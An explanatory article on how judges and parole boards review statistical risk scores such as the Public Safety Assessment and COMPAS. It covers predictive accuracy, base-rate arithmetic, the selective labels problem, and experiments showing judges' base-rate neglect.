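# Human review of algorithmic risk scores in pretrial and parole decisions

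## How risk scores reach judges and parole boards

Courts, prisons and parole boards in the United States and elsewhere use statistical risk scores to estimate whether a person, if released, will appear in court and whether the police will arrest them again. A risk score is a number or band that a fixed formula computes from recorded facts about a person, such as age and past convictions. The score rarely determines the decision by itself. A reviewer, who may be a judge, court commissioner, officer or parole board member, weighs it with other information from the file or the courtroom and may depart from it. The reviewer's freedom to depart is the main safeguard against a score that is wrong.

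The CSG Justice Center (2020), a US policy organisation, dates structured risk tools to the 1970s. Before then, officials relied on unstructured judgement. Some still do, although evidence suggests it is not particularly accurate. Early tools scored mainly fixed facts such as sex, age and criminal history, and later ones added circumstances that can change, such as work or drug use. By 2018, more than 60 US jurisdictions, with a quarter of the country's population, used such tools before trial, according to *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee, 2020).

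Two kinds of human mistake affect whether human review works as a safeguard. The first is base-rate neglect, which means judging a probability from the details of a case while giving too little weight to the base rate, or how common the outcome is in the person's group. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) found that about 6% of felony defendants in two New Mexico judicial districts faced a new arrest or charge for violence before their cases closed. A reviewer who reads a disturbing police report may forget that the other 94% did not. The second mistake is automation bias, which means following a machine's output, or failing to look further, when other available information should have changed the decision. A judge makes this mistake by detaining someone because of a "high risk" label without noticing that the convictions behind it belong to another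 person with the same name.

### The Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is the easiest tool to explain because its whole formula is public. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a US philanthropy, created it in 2013 from 1.5 million court cases in nearly 300 jurisdictions. Only about half of those cases were usable. In the rest, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the national initiative that now supports the tool, the person had stayed in jail or the data were incomplete. Nobody can observe whether a jailed person would have come to court, so outcomes exist only for people whom judges released. This is called the selective labels problem, and it affects the whole field.

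The PSA is an actuarial tool that works like an insurer's table. Staff look up nine factors in criminal justice databases, and the formula assigns points for each. It produces separate results for missing court, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. The points below come from *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026), a study of the tool in Multnomah County, Oregon. Two of the rows (any prior conviction, and a violent charge against someone aged 20 or younger) combine other factors.

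| Factor | Missed court | New arrest | Violence flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current offence is violent and person is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 |
| Another charge pending at the time | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Any prior conviction | 1 | – | 1 |
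| Prior violent convictions: one or two / three or more | – | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Missed court in past two years: once / more often | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 | – |
| Missed court more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Maximum | 7 | 13 | 7 |

The formula then converts each of the first two totals to a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 6. For instance, seven points for new arrest become a 5. The violence total becomes a yes/no flag, with "yes" at four points or more.

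Police arrest a 21-year-old for stealing a car. He has another charge pending, one misdemeanour conviction, and one missed court date last year. His score for missing court is 4, based on 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed date. His score for new arrest is 5, based on 7 points: 2 for his age, 3 for the pending charge, and 1 each for the conviction and the missed date. If he were 23 with the same record, his new-arrest score would be 4. He also has two points towards the violence flag, which are too few to trigger it. If the current charge were violent, he would have four points and the flag would appear. The definition of a violent charge varies by place. In Multnomah County, a group of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, victims' advocates and community representatives drew up the list, which includes first-degree burglary.

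The recommendation comes from a separate local table, originally called the Decision-Making Framework (DMF), which matches each combination of scores and charges to a decision. Each jurisdiction writes its own table. The one that the City of New Orleans adopted has five risk levels, and a violence flag moves a defendant up one level. The same scores can therefore lead to different recommendations in different counties, because local policies and budgets differ.

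The official version of this table changed in 2018, when Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that now manages the foundation, released the PSA to the public. It replaced the DMF with a Release Conditions Matrix, which is for use only after a judge has decided to release someone. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* asks jurisdictions to remove recommendations of detention and cash bail from their tables, and to drop automatic "bump-ups" for serious charges. It also advises against colouring cells orange or red, because most people in those cells succeed on release and the colour may alarm the reader. Multnomah County follows the newer model, and its judges use the scores only to decide how closely to monitor a person after release. Much of the research on human review comes from places that used the older model.

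### COMPAS and the Level of Service tools

Other tools gather more information and report it differently. COMPAS, a commercial product that Northpointe (now Equivant) first developed in 1998, is the best known, largely because of a dispute over whether it treats Black and white defendants fairly. Its violence score is a weighted sum of five factors: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, problems with work and education, and history of breaking the terms of supervision. The company's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) omits the weights but describes how they can produce results that surprise staff. A 51-year-old man in the top tenth for history of violence, first arrested at 33, can land in the third-lowest tenth for risk of future violence. If he were 25 and first arrested at 16, he would land in the eighth-lowest.

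Those tenths, or deciles, are rankings, not probabilities. A decile of 4 means that about 60% of a comparison group of offenders look riskier and 30% look less risky, so a low decile in a very violent comparison group does not necessarily mean a low risk. COMPAS software then converts deciles into risk labels, with 1 to 4 labeled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In New York, where probation departments used a version of COMPAS, the state's Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) found rearrest rates of 16.9%, 32.7% and 53.8% in the three bands, which means that nearly half of the people labeled high were not rearrested during the study.

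The Level of Service family comes from correctional psychology and is widespread in probation and parole. The *Level of Service Inventory-Revised* has 54 items, and its publisher, MHS, says it helps predict parole outcomes and reoffending. A 2004 successor, the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory, requires an interview and takes 20 to 30 minutes, according to the Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *Level of Service / Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI)*. The tool covers family, work, friends, attitudes and drug use as well as criminal history. The interview yields more information to act on but takes more staff time. Multnomah County stopped using a different interview-based tool in 2023 partly because its staff could not assess everyone who came through the jail.

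Most of these tools are simple sums. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk tools and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that most deployed instruments use older statistical methods, with little machine learning. The PSA's points appear to come from logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor raises the odds of an outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers. Attempts to reconstruct COMPAS also suggest an additive formula. The one exception they could find is a system at the Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole, which uses a random forest, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Simple methods are probably common because a dozen facts about age and record contain few complicated patterns for machine learning to find.

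### Where the human enters

In pretrial cases the reviewer is usually a judge at a first hearing, often within 24 to 36 hours of booking. Faddoul and colleagues report that in San Francisco around 2018, court staff typed in the nine PSA factors by hand and the judge received the scores with guidance on how to interpret them. Manual entry can introduce mistakes, and Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) now prohibit scoring by hand. They also require each report to show the person's result on every factor, so that a judge or defence lawyer can at least spot a wrong entry.

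At hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, later the site of a randomised trial, a commissioner decides between a signature bond, which requires no money up front, and cash bail, and may add conditions such as check-ins (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*). When the PSA and its recommendation are available, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer see them too. The recommendation is not binding. A decision that departs from it is called an override, and adherence is the share of cases in which the decision matches it.

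The PSA's makers accept that judges sometimes have reason to depart from its results. The *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, from the initiative Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, gives the example of a person with no criminal record who faces a first-degree violent charge. The PSA will score that person very low, but the judge is expected to consider the severity of the charge, what the lawyers and any victims report, and the person's work, family and housing. The initiative also asks jurisdictions to limit the kinds of case in which they make exceptions, so that exceptions do not become the norm.

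In prisons and probation offices, the reviewer is more often the officer who completed the assessment, and the review changes the risk level itself. Northpointe expects staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances to which the computer "is not sensitive". It encourages them to override the result and record a reason for supervisors to monitor. MHS's *YLS/CMI* page describes a "professional override" section in the youth version of the Level of Service inventory, where the assessor enters their own estimate of the risk. An override at this stage can shape later decisions, because the next reader may see only the final level.

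Parole board members typically see the risk score in a file that also contains reports on the offence and on conduct in prison. Some boards also structure how members read the file. Members of the Parole Board for England and Wales, for example, use a published Decision-Making Framework when they consider release. Unlike the PSA's table of the same name, it is a structured approach to the decision rather than a grid for converting scores.

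### How well the tools predict

The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who missed court had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2021 systematic review of six pretrial tools by Desmarais and colleagues, which found values from 0.64 to 0.73. For sentencing tools, another review found values from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. These tools rank people better than chance but still get many pairs in the wrong order.

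Two recent local studies of the PSA support this. In New Mexico, Severson and colleagues analysed 10,872 felony cases and found AUCs of 0.713 for missed court appearances, 0.678 for new criminal activity and 0.584 for the violence flag. In Multnomah County, Oregon, Lovins and Magnuson studied 7,077 people booked into jail between June 2023 and December 2025 and found lower AUCs of 0.633, 0.658 and 0.524 for the same three measures. The studies also use different benchmarks. Lovins and Magnuson rate 0.633 "acceptable", while the benchmarks in the New Mexico study put 0.63 at the top of the band for "poor" performance.

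In New Mexico, 90% of people with the lowest missed-court score made their appearances, compared with 48.5% of those with the highest. In Multnomah County, the share who missed court rose from 14.5% at the lowest score to 43.2% at the highest. In both places, about half or more of the people with the highest score still came to court. The violence flag is a much weaker predictor. In New Mexico, 87.3% of people with the flag had no new violent arrest or charge. In Multnomah County, 10.1% of people with the flag were rearrested for violence, compared with 5.8% of those without it. The county had decided from the start to keep the flag out of the report that judges see, and the results supported that choice.

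A tool can rank people well and still mislead about how likely the outcome is. A tool is calibrated if, among people given a 10% risk, about 10% have the outcome. The PSA gives no percentage, so a reader has to get one from somewhere else, and a figure from one place can be wrong in another. *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, from the Superior Court of Calaveras County and Calaveras County Probation Department, labels a new-arrest score of 5, like that of the 21-year-old above, "55% Likely Arrest Free". The observed figure for the same score was 66% in New Mexico and about 70% in Multnomah County. The places differ in their cases and in how they count an arrest, but a judge who applied the Californian figure in either of the other two would overstate the risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report calibration.

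The evidence also has gaps. Poor jail records forced the New Mexico researchers to drop about 80% of their 53,268 cases, and race and ethnicity were missing for 64.6% of the people who remained, so they could not compare accuracy between racial groups. The Multnomah study did make that comparison and found broadly similar AUCs for white, Black and Hispanic people. The tool it examined was weaker in felony cases, with an AUC of only 0.587 for missed court. New Mexico's much better result came entirely from felony cases, so a tool may not perform in one county as it did in another. Arrests are also an imperfect record of crime, since police never learn of many offences.

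### Three separate questions

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that are often confused in arguments about risk scores: whether the tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a human, and whether a human decides better with the tool than without it. Their notation helps show why the answers can differ. The tool's prediction is *f*(*X*), where *X* is the recorded facts. The judge's prediction is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* is information available to the judge but not to the formula, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo, and *ε* is noise, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. An ideal reviewer would use *U* to correct the score and keep *ε* out, while a poor one would ignore *U* and let *ε* affect the decision.

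These validation studies test only whether *f*(*X*) comes close to what happens. Comparing *f*(*X*) with *g* is harder. Laboratory experiments usually give people the same list of facts that the formula uses, which removes most of the *U* and *ε* present in a real hearing. Court records have the selective labels problem, and a judge's decision may reflect more than the judge's prediction. A sentence, for example, may also be meant to punish or deter. Lovins and Magnuson state that pretrial tools predict more accurately than professional judgement alone, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the results of direct comparisons in criminal justice as mixed.

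A risk tool might predict better than judges without improving their decisions, because they ignore it, or because they follow it in easy cases and override it in cases where it was right. A tool that predicts less well than a judge could still help if it reduced random variation in decisions. Severson and colleagues give the standard advice that New Mexico's judges should combine the PSA with their own discretion and the particulars of each case. However, they evaluated only the scores, so their study provides no evidence on whether discretion makes decisions more or less accurate.

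## The arithmetic of base rates, and what a reviewer could correct

When an outcome is rare, most of the people a tool flags for it will never have it, even if the tool is fairly good at distinguishing people who will from people who won't. This follows from arithmetic alone, and it determines how much a reviewer could correct.

### A violence flag and 1,000 defendants

Suppose a court releases 1,000 defendants and police arrest 50 of them (5%) for a violent offence before their cases end. A tool had flagged 30 of those 50 people (60%) and 190 of the other 950 (20%). The flag's positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who are later arrested for a violent offence, is 30 out of 220, or 13.6%.

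The flag is still informative. Of the 780 people without it, 20 (2.6%) were arrested for a violent crime, so flagged people were about five times as likely to be arrested for one. However, a judge who detained everyone with a flag would jail 190 people who would not have been arrested for a violent crime in order to stop 30 who would.

People easily confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are false. The tool flags 190 of the 950 people who have no violent arrest, so its false positive rate is 20%. But it flags only 220 people in total, so 86% of its flags are false. A judge who hears that the tool has a 20% false positive rate may wrongly conclude that a flag is 80% likely to be right. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because the tool classifies 790 of the 1,000 people correctly, while a rule that flagged nobody would classify 950 correctly.

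Bayes' rule gives the same result in a form that is more useful for thinking about reviewers. It works with odds, which compare the number of people who have the outcome with the number who do not. Before anyone looks at the flag, the odds of a violent arrest are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The tool's likelihood ratio is the rate at which it flags people who have the outcome, divided by the rate at which it flags people who do not. Here that is 60% divided by 20%, or 3. The rule is:

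odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The odds after the flag are therefore 3 to 19, or 3 people in every 22, which is again 13.6%. The base rate sets the starting odds, and tripling very low odds still leaves them low. If half of all defendants had a violent arrest, the same flag would be right 75% of the time.

### What a reviewer adds

Now suppose a reviewer upholds or overrides each of the 220 flags. The result depends on which flags the reviewer overrides.

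| Reviewer | True flags upheld | False flags upheld | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 30 | 190 | 13.6% |
| Upholds 80% of true flags and 50% of false ones | 24 | 95 | 20.2% |
| Upholds 95% of all flags | 28.5 | 180.5 | 13.6% |
| Overrides half of all flags at random | 15 | 95 | 13.6% |
| Upholds 50% of true flags and 80% of false ones | 15 | 152 | 9.0% |

The reviewer who upholds 80% of true flags and 50% of false ones spares 95 people a false flag, but also overrides six true flags, so six people are released and then arrested for a violent offense. We can't determine by arithmetic whether the benefit justifies the harm. Severson and colleagues recommend that courts explicitly consider how much of each kind of error they will tolerate, since any tool or judge will make both.

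A court cannot tell whether review is working from adherence alone, meaning the share of flags that a reviewer upholds. A reviewer with 95% adherence changes almost nothing. A reviewer who overrides half of all flags at random has 50% adherence, but the remaining flags are no more reliable than before. Random overrides are plausible because irrelevant events do affect judges. One study found that judges in Louisiana gave longer juvenile sentences after unexpected losses by the state university's football team.

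If a reviewer upholds a share *a* of the true flags and a share *b* of the false ones, the positive predictive value becomes 30*a* / (30*a* + 190*b*), which is higher than 30/220 only when *a* is greater than *b*. Everyone in this group has the same flag, so the reviewer can uphold true flags at a higher rate than false ones only by using information that the flag does not contain. The reviewer in the last row of the table also responds to something beyond the flag, such as a frightening appearance, but as a result upholds false flags at a higher rate than true ones.

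The reviewer's own likelihood ratio is *a* divided by *b*. For the useful reviewer it is 80% divided by 50%, or 1.6, and multiplying the odds of 3 to 19 by 1.6 gives the 20.2% in the table. For half of upheld flags to be right, the odds would have to be even, which takes a likelihood ratio of 19 divided by 3, or about 6.3. A reviewer who upheld 95% of true flags and only 15% of false ones would reach that ratio. That reviewer would need to be about twice as informative as the tool, and would have to achieve this among people the tool does not distinguish.

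A judge may also override the score in the other direction, by deciding that someone without a flag is dangerous. The odds for the unflagged group start at 20 to 760, or 1 to 38, so the judge would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6 just to raise that person's estimated risk to that of the average flagged defendant. A judge who is equally skilled in both directions will therefore be wrong more often when adding a warning than when upholding one.

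### When a reviewer has something to add

A reviewer can meet this condition and still be less accurate than the tool. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with 3,617 emergency patients who had gastrointestinal bleeding. It compared doctors' decisions about whether to admit each patient with a standard score based on nine facts. A rule that admitted everyone who scored above 2 was right in 66% of cases, against 55% for the doctors. The rule missed slightly more of the patients who needed hospital care (3%, against 1% for the doctors).

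The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts and tested the effect of swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the doctors knew nothing beyond the score, the swaps should have helped about as often as they hurt. But 42 swaps made the decisions less accurate and only 2 made them more accurate, so the doctors evidently knew something that the score did not include. They may have known whether a patient took blood thinners, which a doctor can find out by asking.

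A reviewer adds nothing if *Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*, meaning that the reviewer's decision *Ŷ* provides no further information about the outcome *Y* once we know the recorded facts *X*. A judge may also learn useful things by asking, such as whether a defendant has just lost the home where he was going to stay. The hospital result shows that comparing the accuracy of judges and a tool cannot settle whether judges have anything to contribute, though it does not show that judges are good at learning such things.

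Much of what a judge reads is already in the score. Suppose a past violent conviction helped trigger the flag, and the judge then finds the conviction in the file and treats it as a second warning. If the judge gives it a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds rise to 9 to 19 and the apparent risk to 32%, although the judge has learned nothing new and the risk is still 13.6%. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this mistake correlation neglect. In their mathematical model, an accurate tool can make a person's decisions worse if the two share enough evidence and the person counts it twice. When the overlap is very high, either the person alone or the tool alone does better than the person with the tool.

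Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, reach the related conclusion that a decision-maker can be sure of gaining from a model's predictions when their errors are negatively correlated, so that one tends to be too high where the other is too low. They looked for this condition in forecasting benchmarks, not in courts. Judges and pretrial tools both rely heavily on criminal records, so they may well tend to err in the same direction.

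### How often real flags are right

The invented flag is slightly more reliable than the real ones. The table below gives results for the PSA's violence flag in four places. The New Mexico figures come from Severson and colleagues, and the Multnomah County figures from Lovins and Magnuson. The Kentucky figures come from the Arnold Foundation's *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment* (2014), which covers 56,866 people released in the second half of 2013. The Harris County, Texas, figures come from *PSA Research*, a set of study summaries from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR). The overall rates for Multnomah County and Kentucky are calculated from the published figures.

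| Place | Share flagged | Violent arrest: flagged | Violent arrest: not flagged | Violent arrest: everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico (two districts) | 13% | 12.7% | 4.7% | 6% |
| Multnomah County, Oregon | 7% | 10.1% | 5.8% | about 6% |
| Harris County, Texas | – | 10.2% | 3.6% | – |
| Kentucky | 6% | 8.6% | 0.5% | about 1% |

In all four places, at least 87% of flagged people had no new violent arrest. The published figures also imply that the flag identified only about 28% of people who had a new violent arrest or charge in New Mexico, and about 11% in Multnomah County. Its likelihood ratio was roughly 2.4 in New Mexico and 1.7 in Multnomah County, compared with 3 in the invented example.

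Kentucky's flag was much better at telling people apart, with a likelihood ratio of about 9, but it had the lowest positive predictive value of the four because only about 1% of released defendants there had a new violent arrest. For upheld flags to be right half the time, a reviewer's decisions to uphold them would need a likelihood ratio of about 7 in New Mexico and nearly 11 in Kentucky.

APPR also gives base rates of violent arrest for three other counties: 4.2% in Thurston County, Washington, 7% in Fulton County, Georgia, and 8.3% in Pierce County, Washington. Other kinds of misconduct are more common. In Pierce County, 32.5% of released people missed court, and at that base rate a warning with a likelihood ratio of 3 would be right 59% of the time. False flags are therefore a much worse problem for violence, the outcome that judges probably fear most.

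These rates are approximate. When the New Mexico researchers checked the state's data against court records by hand, they found discrepancies about new violence in 4.3% of cases, which is a large error for an outcome with a base rate of 6%. Jurisdictions also count outcomes differently. The New Mexico study covered only felony defendants and included new charges as well as arrests, which may explain part of the gap with Kentucky.

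Tools for people who already have a conviction show the same dependence on base rates. A systematic review combined the average accuracy of the Static-99R, which predicts sexual reoffending, with current reconviction rates from different countries. If 2% of people have a new sexual conviction, only about 6% of those rated high risk will have one. If the base rate is 13%, about 33% will. The Level of Service Inventory-Revised predicts reoffending of any kind, which is far more common, and its positive predictive value ranged from 36% to 63%. Ratings below high risk were more often correct. In the 2% scenario, about 99% of people the Static-99R did not rate high risk would have no new sexual conviction, compared with 98% of the whole group.

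### Three base-rate errors

The label "elevated risk of violence" means that a defendant's risk is higher than that of other defendants, which may be very low. A judge who takes it to mean that violence is likely makes the simplest base-rate mistake. The Arnold Foundation correctly announced that flagged defendants in Kentucky were 17 times as likely as others to have a new violent arrest. But the rate was only 8.6% among flagged defendants, compared with about 0.5% among the others.

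A calibrated probability prevents this error because it already includes the base rate. If a report gives a calibrated risk of 14%, that figure already reflects both the starting odds and the likelihood ratio. A judge who lowers it because violence is rare would be counting the base rate twice. A label does not show the base rate, so each reader has to guess it.

Severson and colleagues suggest that courts give judges predicted probabilities and explain the uncertainty in those probabilities. Faddoul and colleagues propose a tool that attaches an error rate to every prediction and makes no prediction when the uncertainty is too high, leaving the case to the judge. They hope seeing the error rate will make judges more critical of recommendations to detain. The choice of error rate would matter a great deal, because in the invented example a court could truthfully print either "20%" or "86%"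 beside the flag, but a judge deciding about the person in the courtroom needs the 86%.

Another error is to let vivid details displace the base rate. Suppose a police report describes a brutal assault, and such reports are three times as common among people who go on to have a violent arrest as among those who do not. A judge who reasons from the report alone in effect starts from even odds and ends up at 3 to 1, or 75%. Starting from the true odds of 1 to 19, the judge should end up at 3 to 19, or 13.6%. If such reports are equally common in both groups, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the report should not change the estimate. The assault may still matter for other reasons, such as the seriousness of the charge or the safety of a particular victim.

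The base rate can also be wrong because the score comes from another place or period. If the invented flag were used in a county where 2% of defendants have a violent arrest, it would produce 12 true flags and 196 false ones per 1,000 people. Its positive predictive value would be 5.8%, compared with 25% in a county with a base rate of 10%. The flag would look the same to a judge in either county. Base rates also differ between groups of defendants within one county, which raises separate questions of fairness.

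Base rates also change over time. In Lucas County, Ohio, the rate of new arrests before trial fell from 20% to 15% after the county introduced the PSA along with other changes, according to APPR. A percentage calculated from the earlier years would have been too high for the later ones. The risk factors can also lose their predictive value. Severson and colleagues cite an earlier study of Bernalillo County, New Mexico, that found almost no correlation between the PSA's age factors and the outcomes they are supposed to predict.

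Reviewers are well placed to notice only the first of these errors. A judge can see that a label comes without a number and ask for one. Being swayed by vivid details is the judge's own error, and the formula does not make it. A judge has almost no way to detect a score from the wrong place or period. One who releases 20 flagged people in a year should expect about three violent arrests if the positive predictive value is 13.6%, and about one if it is 5.8%, but chance could easily produce either result in either county. Finding the error takes an analyst with hundreds or thousands of local cases. A reviewer can see a mistake about one person, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else, but correcting it does not fix a base rate that is wrong for everyone.

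### Why experience does not teach the base rate

Judges are less able to learn base rates on the job than weather forecasters are, because a forecaster finds out every day whether it rained, while a judge finds out only about the people who went free. The selective labels problem therefore affects human learning as much as it affects statistical tools. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) expresses the problem in notation. We want to know P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the chance of the outcome given the facts of the case, but the records contain only P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1), the chance among people for whom the human decision *D* allowed the outcome to be observed. In bail cases, those are the people whom judges released.

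Suppose a judge detains all 220 flagged people in the invented example. The judge will see 20 violent arrests among the 780 people released, and every visible mistake will be a decision to release. The judge won't see that 190 of the detained people would have had no violent arrest if released, and so will have no evidence that most flags are false. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes an extreme theoretical case in which a rule accepts only one type of person and everyone of that type has the same outcome. The rule's records then contain no evidence about anyone else.

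The outcomes a judge sees after overriding some flags can mislead. The useful reviewer in the earlier example releases 101 flagged people, of whom six (5.9%) have a violent arrest. That judge may conclude that the flag greatly exaggerates the danger, but the rate for all flagged people is 13.6%. The rate among those released is lower only because the judge was good at choosing whom to release. A judge who chose at random would see a rate of 13.6% and judge the flag's reliability correctly, but would appear to be doing worse.

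Even for people who are released, the feedback is slow and hard to interpret. In New Mexico, released defendants spent an average of 114 days in the community before their cases closed. The court had ordered supervision for 39% of the people in the study, so a judge cannot easily tell whether someone who stayed out of trouble was already low-risk or responded to supervision. Publicity adds to the imbalance, because a released person's crime can be reported but nobody can identify a detained person who would have harmed no one. Faddoul and colleagues mention a murder in San Francisco by a man who was released before trial after an inaccurate assessment rated him low-risk.

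The same gap affects the published base rates. The New Mexico study left out people who stayed in custody throughout their cases, including those whom judges detained as dangerous. If judges are good at spotting danger, the base rate among all defendants is higher than 6%, and flags may be right more often than the validation studies suggest. Figures from Fulton County give some reason to doubt that detained people are very different from those released. Nearly 40% of the 13,965 people jailed there for their whole pretrial period had one of the two lowest scores for missing court, while about 10% of the people released had one of the two highest. Judges may have been responding to facts that the score leaves out, or they may have been inconsistent. Researchers can recover some of the missing outcomes by comparing strict judges with lenient ones, but no judge can do this from their own cases.

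## Experiments on how judges and others read base rates and risk labels

Psychologists usually study base-rate neglect by giving people short written problems with a known answer. The most famous is the cab problem, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky devised in the early 1970s. In a city, 85% of cabs are blue and 15% are green. A cab hits someone at night and drives away, and a witness says it was green. Tests show that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was green?

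The most common answer to the cab problem is 80%, but the correct answer is 41%. Blue cabs are so common that those mistaken for green outnumber the green cabs correctly identified. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, Bar-Hillel (1977) reports that 80% was also the median answer among 147 people in three studies. She gave about 45 problems of this kind to some 1,500 people, mostly applicants to the Hebrew University who answered them during their entrance exams and so had good reason to try. Changing the colours, the numbers or the order of the facts in the cab problem did not remove the error.

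Bar-Hillel argues that people ignore the base rate because they think it is irrelevant. They can combine two uncertain facts when both seem to matter. When she described two witnesses who disagreed about the colour, one right 80% of the time and the other 70%, all but one of 27 people answered between 50% and 60%. She also cites an experiment by Lyon and Slovic in which half of the participants agreed that only the witness was relevant, even though another option gave the correct argument for using both the witness and the base rate.

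In her account, a fact seems relevant if it is about the particular case or looks like a cause of the outcome. To test this, she described a pumping station with two motors, one of which had caused 85% of past breakdowns and the other 15%. After a new breakdown, a device that is right 80% of the time identifies the second motor as the cause. The arithmetic is the same as for the cabs, but the base rate now seems to describe the condition of each motor, and the median answer was 40%. Other problems worked less well. Across seven problems she designed to make both facts seem equally relevant, the median of 220 answers was 60%, and 80% was still the most common answer.

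The rate of violent arrest among a county's defendants has neither feature, since it describes other people and does not seem to cause anything this defendant will do. A police report is about the defendant in the courtroom, so a judge will probably give it more weight. Legal training may reinforce this habit because, as Bar-Hillel notes, courts often exclude base-rate evidence as irrelevant, sometimes for sound legal reasons.

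She also cites a 1973 experiment in which Hammerton left the base rate out of a similar problem, and the participants showed no sign of noticing that they needed it. Hammerton's result suggests that many judges who see a "high risk" label would not think to ask how many people with that label are arrested.

### Judges and the falling barrel

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, tested whether 167 federal magistrate judges made this and four other common errors of judgement. The judges filled in a short questionnaire at an educational conference. One problem, based on an English case from 1863, described a passer-by who was injured by a barrel that fell while workers were hoisting it into a warehouse. Safety inspectors had found that:

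- workers secure 1 barrel in 1,000 negligently;
- a negligently secured barrel has a 90% chance of breaking loose;
- a safely secured barrel has a 1% chance of breaking loose.

The judges chose one of four ranges for the probability that negligence caused the accident: 0–25%, 26–50%, 51–75% or 76–100%. The correct figure is 8.3%, because out of 100,000 barrels, 90 would fall after negligent work and 999 after careful work.

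*Blinking on the Bench* (2007), by the same researchers, reports that about 40% of the judges chose the correct range and about 40% chose the highest range, the furthest from correct. The judges who chose the highest range had probably confused the chance that a badly secured barrel will fall with the chance that a fallen barrel was badly secured. A judge who misreads a flag's false positive rate makes the same kind of mistake.

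Judges did better on this problem than doctors, fewer than 20% of whom solved a nearly identical medical problem. Guthrie and colleagues concluded that judges were somewhat less prone to the error than lay people. Judges had no such advantage on three of the other four errors, according to a summary in *Judging by Heuristic* (2002). Their 40% score on the barrel problem is still not high, since random guessing would be right 25% of the time. *‘Cognitive Traps’ Ensnare Judges Taking Instant Survey*, in the ABA Journal, reports that 34% of an audience at an American Bar Association meeting got the problem right and 36.2% chose the worst answer.

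Judges who make this kind of mistake may not doubt their answers. For their 2007 article, Guthrie and colleagues gave Florida trial judges three puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but 69% of the 252 judges who attempted all three puzzles said 10 cents. The judges who said 10 cents guessed, on average, that 91% of their colleagues would get the puzzle right, while those who solved it guessed 65%. Years of experience made no significant difference to judges' scores on the puzzles. If judges can't tell when their intuition is wrong, they are unlikely to know when to check a risk score against the base rate.

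### Percentages, frequencies and labels

Courts may find it easier to change the wording of a risk report than to change how judges reason. Some of the best evidence that wording matters comes from forensic clinicians, the psychologists and psychiatrists who assess patients for courts and secure hospitals. For *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (2000), Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor sent questionnaires to 1,487 of them and received 409 replies. The clinicians read summaries of real cases and judged how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of leaving hospital. They saw a patient as much more dangerous when the risk was given as a frequency, such as 20 out of 100 patients, than when it was given as a comparable percentage. The researchers attribute this to frequencies making people picture the patients who become violent.

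The answer scale also affected the clinicians' own estimates. They gave lower probabilities when it had more options at the low end, and teaching them how to make such judgements did not remove the effect. A court that asks reviewers for their own risk estimates may therefore get different numbers if it changes the scale.

A follow-up with 226 clinical psychologists gave a more mixed result. In *Communicating violence risk*, Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues (2002) found that stating risks as frequencies and describing violence vividly both made decisions more cautious, but only among psychologists who worked in forensic facilities. It isn't clear why the others were unaffected, though people who work with violent patients may find it easier to imagine violence.

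Judges seem less sensitive to format. In *Communicating violence risk: judicial decision making in involuntary civil commitments*, 403 US judges, only 18% of those contacted, each read one of ten versions of a case about whether to confine a person to a psychiatric hospital. They rated risk categories as stronger evidence than percentages or frequencies, but no format led to stricter rulings than the others. Rulings did vary with the judges' legal philosophy and with how much they feared releasing someone who would turn out to be violent.

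The judges preferred categories, even though this format gives the least information about how common violence is. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* describes a study in which jurors who heard "medium risk" without a number severely overestimated the chance of violence. However, their sentencing and release decisions were no different from those of other jurors. People can badly misread a label without it changing their decision, especially if they were going to be cautious anyway.

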